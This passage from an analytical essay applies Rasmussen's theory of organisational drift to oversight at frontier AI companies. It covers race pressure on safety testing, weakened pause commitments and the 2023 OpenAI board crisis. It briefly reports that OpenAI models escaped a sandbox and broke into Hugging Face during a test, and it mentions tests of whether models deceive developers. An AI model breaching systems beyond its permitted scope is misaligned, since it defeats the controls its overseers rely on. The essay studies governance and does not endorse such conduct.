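Neither inquiry describes a meeting where anyone decided to weaken all the layers. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had already explained, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), how they can weaken without such a decision. Rules never settle every detail of a job. Workers look for easier ways to do it, and managers press them to do it more cheaply. People try small variations and tend to keep the ones that save time or money. Over the years, the whole organisation drifts towards the boundary of safe operation.

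Having several defences makes this drift hard to see. If someone weakens one defence, nothing happens, because the others still hold. The shortcut looks safe and becomes normal practice. Meanwhile, people in other departments, under the same pressure to save money, are weakening the other defences. Each person's actual safety margin depends on decisions they cannot see.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people, after leaving port with its bow doors open. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles and the ferry carried too many passengers, which made it less stable. Managers had moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it. Rasmussen argues that in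 such cases, preventing the final mistake would probably only postpone the accident until another mistake triggered it.

Rasmussen's earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, points out that the protection from several layers depends on how long each fault goes unnoticed, as well as on whether the faults are independent. An alarm that breaks once a year is out of action 0.3% of the time if someone notices within a day, but half the time if nobody notices for six months. Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them less frequent. The paper also predicts that separate safety departments will suffer first under economic pressure, because a successful one has no visible results.

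A bigger safety margin may not help for long, since people tend to use it up. Safety campaigns counter this tendency, but only while they last. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them.

This account is persuasive, but its evidence comes mostly from studying accidents afterwards. Rasmussen does not compare the organisations that had accidents with others that faced the same pressure and had none, so the paper cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. The paper also includes Chernobyl in a list of accidents it attributes to cost pressure in a competitive environment, but Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no competitors.

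### The trouble with the word "defence"

The term "lines of defence" fits these cases poorly, because the danger came from the organisations' own trades, ratings and aircraft rather than from outside, and the layers of oversight were not independent. The same revenue paid for all of them, and the same managers or deadlines often governed them. A bank's risk managers, for example, draw their salaries from the profits of the trades they are supposed to question.

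Schuett collects several criticisms of the three lines model. The second line may sit so close to the profit-seekers that it starts to share their attitude to risk, and it often lacks the expertise to challenge them. Critics also complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In *Why the Three Lines Model Solves the Wrong Problem*, the company chair Richard Anderson adds that people soften and reframe warnings as they pass them between departments, so each line can do its own job well while the organisation gradually gets into trouble. Anderson draws on long experience of boards but offers no data.

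The Institute of Internal Auditors dropped "defence" from the name in July 2020, but for a different reason. In its announcement, *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), the institute explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. It refreshed the model in July 2026, and the new version calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties, according to the institute's *Statements of Position* (2026). The core structure is the same, however, and the new name does not address the shared foundation. Protecht notes that some financial regulators still say "defence".

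Defenders of the model reply that banks applied it badly. Britain's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors welcomed the parliamentary commission's report and read it as criticizing banks for blurring the boundaries between the lines. The institute's policy paper, *The three lines of defence*, says that the model is not a complete solution and that much depends on the internal auditors' standing and resources. Schuett also accepts that poor implementation could explain the past failures.

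A recent analysis by the same institute gives this view some support. City AM's *‘Wake-up call’ for UK financial firms* reports that the institute analysed 97 enforcement cases brought by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and concluded that more than half involved firms "not getting the basics right". Internal auditors had reportedly already warned many of the companies. If so, the third line noticed problems, but its warnings were not enough. The institute represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

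The reply works best if firms apply the model badly for reasons unrelated to the pressure to take risks, such as inexperience. If the pressure that pushes traders to take risks also leads managers to underpay the risk department and ignore the auditors, then poor application is part of the correlated failure. Rasmussen's account predicts this. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare firms under similar pressure with and without strong second and third lines, but no such study seems to exist.

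### How far AI companies resemble these cases

All three cases are well known because oversight failed, so they show that layers can fail together but not how often. Schuett warns that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, which focus more on research and create a broader range of risks.

Oversight at frontier AI companies closely resembles oversight at Boeing. Much of the evidence about whether an AI model is safe comes from employees of the company that wants to release it, and directors and outside evaluators depend heavily on their work. Rivals' releases also press companies to move faster, as the Airbus A320neo pressed Boeing. External evaluators resemble credit rating agencies less closely. AI companies choose their evaluators and decide what to show them, but they do not always pay them, and regulators do not yet rely on an evaluator's verdict as a measure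 of safety.

AI companies have no equivalent of the FAA, which had to certify the MAX before it could carry passengers and which grounded it after the second crash. No American or European regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. AI therefore has one less layer of oversight, though that layer may be less valuable than it appears. In both banking and aviation, the regulator yielded to much the same pressures as the companies. A licensing body for AI could do the same if it relied on the companies' own tests, or if the government funding it was eager for the industry to grow.

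Some AI companies have protections that Boeing lacked. OpenAI has a committee of directors that can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company.

Measurement is harder in AI than in aviation. Engineers know how to test what happens when a sensor fails, and a plane crash is obvious. Tests of whether a model would deceive its developers are much newer, and the harm from a bad release might be hard to trace. Rasmussen observes that no control system performs better than its measurements. Banking is probably the better comparison here, since losses there built up for years, hidden by risk models that senior people trusted but did not understand.

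AI also changes faster. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and it carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. AI companies often replace their leading models sooner than that. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, so lawmakers had turned to general duties, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards. Frequent releases do give companies more practice at reviewing models, but if a weakened layer has no visible effect, a company could review many models without learning that it has lost its margin of safety.

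## How race pressure shortens tests and loosens commitments

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. It is probably the most important common cause of correlated failure at frontier AI companies, because a rival's launch can leave the safety team, the directors and the outside evaluators with less time to examine a model, even though they have different employers. It also gives the company a reason to relax its safety rules.

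Competition puts more pressure on some parts of an AI company than on others. A company pays for safety research upfront, but rivals can copy many of the results. A bad accident would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the harm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that conditions like these, together with a race for market share, lead companies to invest too little in safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in finding a problem that insurers could fix, but the reasoning is standard economics.

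### One launch date for every reviewer

Suppose a company plans 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. The safety team gets 15 days for its tests, outside evaluators get 10, and the directors get 5 to read the results and decide. Then a rival announces a similar model, and managers bring the launch forward by 12 days. The safety team has a list of tests it must complete, so it gives up only 3 days. That leaves the evaluators with 4 days and the directors with 2. (These numbers are invented.)

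When a rival's announcement leads a company to bring its launch forward, the safety team, external evaluators and board all lose time, and the board loses the largest share because it comes last. The directors must also judge results from a rushed safety team and comments from evaluators who barely got started. A shared deadline therefore makes sequential dependence more harmful too. The same thing happens without a rival's announcement if training overruns and nobody moves the launch.

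Race pressure may also change the tests. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies design tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible. Their paper is mainly about AI's harms to people of different ages, and it doesn't measure how often companies do this. But a team with four days for testing will probably choose tests it already knows how to run.

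The best-known example of short safety testing is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that staff had one week to do it. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) put it at nine days, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days to evaluate OpenAI's newer models.

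The argument that automation makes shorter tests adequate is partly convincing. A computer can put thousands of virology questions to a model overnight, and an extra month wouldn't improve the answers. Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for, or when a model's abilities are hard to elicit.

In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline. According to Anthropic (2026), the extra time improved the evaluations by letting staff refine their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

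So even three days can matter. But the deadline in this case came from a safety policy rather than a rival, so a rule that requires frequent tests can make each test worse. With the longer interval, however, a model can gain more abilities before anyone checks.

Companies also get little credit for taking longer to test their models. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for more advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that companies struggle to make credible commitments about safety and that others struggle to verify how safe they are. According to Meyer's article, Brundage thought this encouraged corner-cutting across the industry. If customers can't tell a model that had three months of testing from one that had a week, the more careful company loses time without getting any market advantage from it.

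### Reviews that can finish after the decision

Even a thorough outside review can come too late. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

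When an outside review takes place, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The directors and trustees could therefore finish their own review weeks before they see the outside reviewers' comments. Anthropic wrote that it would try to have the outside review finished first and might require this later. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the same wording.

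The February policy required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and its public version left out information that readers would need to judge the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened this part of the policy by giving the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Because these reports come out every few months rather than with each launch, they don't have to be ready on the day a rival forces a release. But when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also publish an account of how the model changes the analysis, and that work is still tied to the launch date. For a risky model that it uses only internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an account after determining that the model falls under the policy, so staff may be relying on the model before anyone outside the company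 knows about the risk.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Race pressure also affects what companies promise to do if a test goes badly. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with three others that depend on its competitors.

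| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it matches them |
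| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In February, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It has since revised the definition.

None of the three promises covers a situation that Anthropic could easily be in, where it is roughly level with its rivals and at least one of them has weak safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply without a clear lead, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't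 show that its risks are contained. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to show this, the chance that all four could would be only 41% (0.8⁴).

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

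Clauses like these link failures at companies that share no managers, directors or evaluators. If one company's board ignores its evaluators and releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the standard enforced at a second company can fall, even though that company's safety team, directors and evaluators may be doing their jobs well. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's limits the fall, but that limit still depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. The companies must also judge their rivals' safeguards from outside, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

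Anthropic added a check for cases where the risk that other companies' models already pose is a major part of the argument for going ahead. In these cases, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the Risk Report without explicit approval from both the board and the trust. This gives the trust a more direct say than its usual power to elect directors.

### The case for loosening a promise

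Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

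Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the argument. In his example, a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it. If each believes it is the most careful, they all keep going, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests.

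Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a different reason: a strict rule put pressure on staff to understate what models could do, because an honest answer might have forced a pause that nobody wanted. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One would expect pressure to affect a subjective judgement with expensive consequences, though this doesn't show that anyone bent the result.

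If Karnofsky is right, the old rule was damaging the safety team's reports, which the board, the trust and outside reviewers all depend on. A softer rule could make those reports more honest, but it also weakens the obligation to act on them. Softening the rule is worthwhile only if someone acts on bad news even when no rule requires it.

OpenAI's thresholds are also open to interpretation. After OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, observers asked whether the models had crossed a threshold for hacking ability. That threshold requires a model to find zero-day exploits (which use flaws not yet known to the software's makers) "of all severity levels". Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the exploits in the breach were severe enough to count. A company under pressure to launch can interpret such wording in its own favour without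 openly breaking its policy.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines. The institute has campaigned for a pause. Race pressure would explain why four competitors weakened or dropped the same kind of promise, but they may also have copied one another or learned separately that their early promises were badly designed.

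In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it. By July the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, when race pressure may be strongest.

### Slowing down in 2026

Companies did sometimes slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its upcoming system Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and held off on its largest planned run. Many research projects involving Astra also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical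 model, so a written threshold seems to have worked here. The Hugging Face breach may have mattered as much, though OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to it.

OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. A company has good reasons to revise a rule at that point, because it knows much more about the danger than when it wrote the rule. But that is also when the rule starts to restrict what the company can do. Even while describing the new precautions, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field.

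Many people inside the companies regard this urgency as a problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one. The signers included Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. This is true of the industry as a whole but, as the signers argued, not of any one company in it.

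In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without the government's support.

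Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is arguably such an agreement. Even if the suit fails, it could make executives more reluctant to discuss slowing down together, which is the most direct remedy for race pressure.

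Legislation would avoid this problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that in November Amodei called for laws that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A law that binds every company in a country removes the excuse that a domestic rival might not follow it.

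### Anthropic's six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' abilities to alignment and other projects. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

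Outsiders can't easily check what a delay like this involves. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were only a cover for racing ahead. Dearnaley counted the transfer of researchers among several sacrifices beyond the delay. Anthropic itself had pointed out the difficulty of checking in June, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it thought a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about Anthropic's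 earlier, temporary slowdown. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably also require an international agreement.

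Anthropic adopted a second measure as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

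Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two", but by this estimate the waiting period falls far short of that. The six-week training delay is also much shorter, though Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would use up much of a lead of a few months while giving safety research only a small part of the time it may need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

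A delay could help oversight more than its effect on the arrival of superintelligence suggests, because it gives every layer more time at once. In the earlier worked example, halving the time under pressure would cut the joint failure rate from 1.88% to about 0.94%, as much as adding a fourth exposed layer would. Anthropic's delay will help this way only if the people who review the model get some of the extra weeks and the company doesn't try to make up the lost time by shortening the tests before launch.

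## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired CEO Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. The episode is the most direct test yet of whether a frontier AI company's board can use its formal power.

The nonprofit's bylaws clearly let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. (The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in a 2025 restructuring.) Microsoft, the most important investor, had no seat on the board.

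Most of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath in October 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard from him and others in April and May 2026. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than anonymous quotes in the press, but nearly every witness had something at stake.

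| Witness | Part in the events of 2023 | Possible source of bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | Directors who voted to fire Altman | Lost their seats over it |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist; voted to fire Altman, then changed sides | Founded a rival company, but still owns part of OpenAI and thinks it is probably paying his lawyers |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; interim CEO for two days | Runs a rival company |
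| Shivon Zilis | Director until early 2023 | Works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety researcher | Left over safety |
| Satya Nadella | CEO of Microsoft | Microsoft was a defendant and owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Sam Altman | CEO | Defendant |

### What the directors weren't told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner, an AI policy researcher, testified that the board learned of the release from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication, The Standard reported.

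The directors couldn't count on hearing about a new product before the public did, even if management didn't tell them about ChatGPT only because the launch didn't seem worth mentioning. That is possible, since ChatGPT ran on a type of model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and few people expected it to become a sensation.

Other gaps concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

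Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had reviewed it. According to the same newspaper, one director heard about this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The release in India was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

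Murati described a similar problem one level down. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the panel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites a New Yorker account that identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and got a different answer. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She sent the model for review anyway, so the safeguard held in this case, but it depended on her checking a claim she could easily have accepted.

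If these accounts are accurate, the board had a severe sequential dependence problem, and directors learned of gaps in their information only by accident or by asking for documents. Toner testified that she was "used to" the board not being informed. McCauley complained that Altman wasn't forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

It also took the directors a long time to see a pattern. Toner says in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any one incident. A director who hears five plausible excuses on different subjects over two years has little reason to act on the fifth unless somebody is keeping track of them all.

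None of this shows that the models were dangerous. A skipped review is worrying only to the extent that it would have caught something, and Toner had limited faith in the panel. She described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Altman disputed testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

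### The 52-page memo

Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened in 2023, when Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board for different reasons.

Six directors remained. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would oppose the firing. The other four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, so the board could fire Altman only if all four agreed.

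In the autumn, Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. At least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

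Ilya Sutskever sent the memo about Altman by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to the whole board because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories came from Murati. For example, Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had been pushed out of a previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he didn't check with Lightcap. Murati was also his source for the claim that Brockman had essentially been fired from an earlier job. Sutskever said he didn't ask Brockman about it because "It didn't occur to me."

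The section about GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board had the same weakness. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon before accusing Altman of misrepresenting Kwon's opinion, and two years later he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati has since given her own account under oath, which makes this charge much stronger than it was in 2023, when the directors had to decide without her testimony.

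The memo named several people the board might want to interview. Sutskever couldn't say whether anyone followed up and didn't recall the directors discussing it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

The directors had evidence besides the memo. Toner and McCauley had themselves been kept in the dark. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. She called Sutskever's approach a starting point. The memo added detail and the support of a respected scientist who worked at the company every day.

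A dispute over Toner's board seat made things worse. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Sutskever confirmed he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at one point, because he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish.

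The four directors were hardly united, and one of them had recently favoured removing another. They were also relying on Murati, an executive who testified that she wanted Altman to stay as CEO despite her complaints, contrary to the memo's recommendation.

### From Friday to Wednesday

Around noon on November 17, Sutskever told Altman of the decision on a video call. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim CEO. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and so did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became chief scientist.

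Sutskever badly misjudged OpenAI's employees, whom he had expected not to "feel strongly either way". By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the board was discussing it. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a charity set up to make AI safe for humanity might do better to close its business than to run it dangerously. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he didn't think these qualified.

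That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever strongly opposed the idea. He recalled that, among the other directors, Toner was the most supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder once linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The lawyer hinted that Toner favoured a rival but didn't establish that this influenced her vote, and Sutskever knew little about the connection.

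On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch and became OpenAI's third CEO in three days.

On Monday, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and several colleagues would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI.

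Counts of the signatures differ slightly, probably because people kept signing. The usual final figure is 745 of 770 employees, or 97%. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (June 2026), relaying Bloomberg, gives more than 700 of about 770. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). That left three board members who still supported the decision.

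Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put that sale at risk, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was CEO again by Wednesday, November 22. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

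### Money, haste and the fear of collapse

Toner and McCauley attributed their defeat to financial pressure, writing in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Much evidence supports this. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's reinstatement and a new board. Nadella testified that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors to serve if Altman returned, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). The Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella called all this "suggestions", but they carried weight because Microsoft had just offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

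It is harder to say how much money influenced the employees, because someone who wanted to sell shares would have signed the letter, but so would someone who admired Altman or didn't want to be the only employee left. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares that weekend, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

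Several witnesses said that the staff wanted to keep the company together. Campbell's testimony on this point is stronger evidence than most because she was a witness for Musk, and it didn't help his side. She had also left OpenAI after what she described as a slow erosion of its safety teams, so she had little reason to present the campaign for Altman favorably. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever gave the same reason for signing the letter.

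The fear of collapse and the influence of money are hard to separate, though, because Microsoft's offer made the collapse plausible. Hundreds of people can't normally leave a company together, since few could be sure of finding work as good elsewhere. Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone removed much of that risk, and each employee who seemed likely to leave then gave the others another reason to go.

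The offer also gave safety-minded employees, even those who fully agreed with Sutskever's memo, a reason to prefer Altman at OpenAI to Altman at Microsoft. If most of the staff moved to Microsoft, they would build much the same AI at a company with no nonprofit board above it.

Sutskever put more of the blame on the board. He still thought it was right to act against a CEO who left executives without correct information, but he testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial he also criticised the legal advice they had accepted. Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors gave almost no justification.

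The board's silence was probably its most damaging mistake. Employees had to choose between Altman and a group of directors they mostly didn't know, who gave them only one vague sentence of explanation. Even Murati pressed the board for a fuller explanation, although much of its evidence came from her. In her deposition, Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. If Murati had publicly supported the firing and given one or two documented examples, she might have changed a lot of minds.

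Sharing the memo with employees might not have been enough. Its examples were about management: conflicting promises, executives played off against each other, and a disputed conversation with a lawyer. Employees might have read all of it and still thought that the company and their shares were worth more with Altman in charge. The board would also have needed a successor whom the staff trusted and some assurance from Microsoft that it wouldn't hire everyone away. Better preparation could have secured the successor, but Microsoft's interests as an investor weighed against giving that assurance.

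Financial pressure and the board's haste therefore both seem necessary to explain what happened. The board might have withstood the pressure, or at least obtained better terms, if it had been more patient and better advised. It might also have survived its mistakes if staff had had no shares to sell and no offer from Microsoft.

### Candour or safety?

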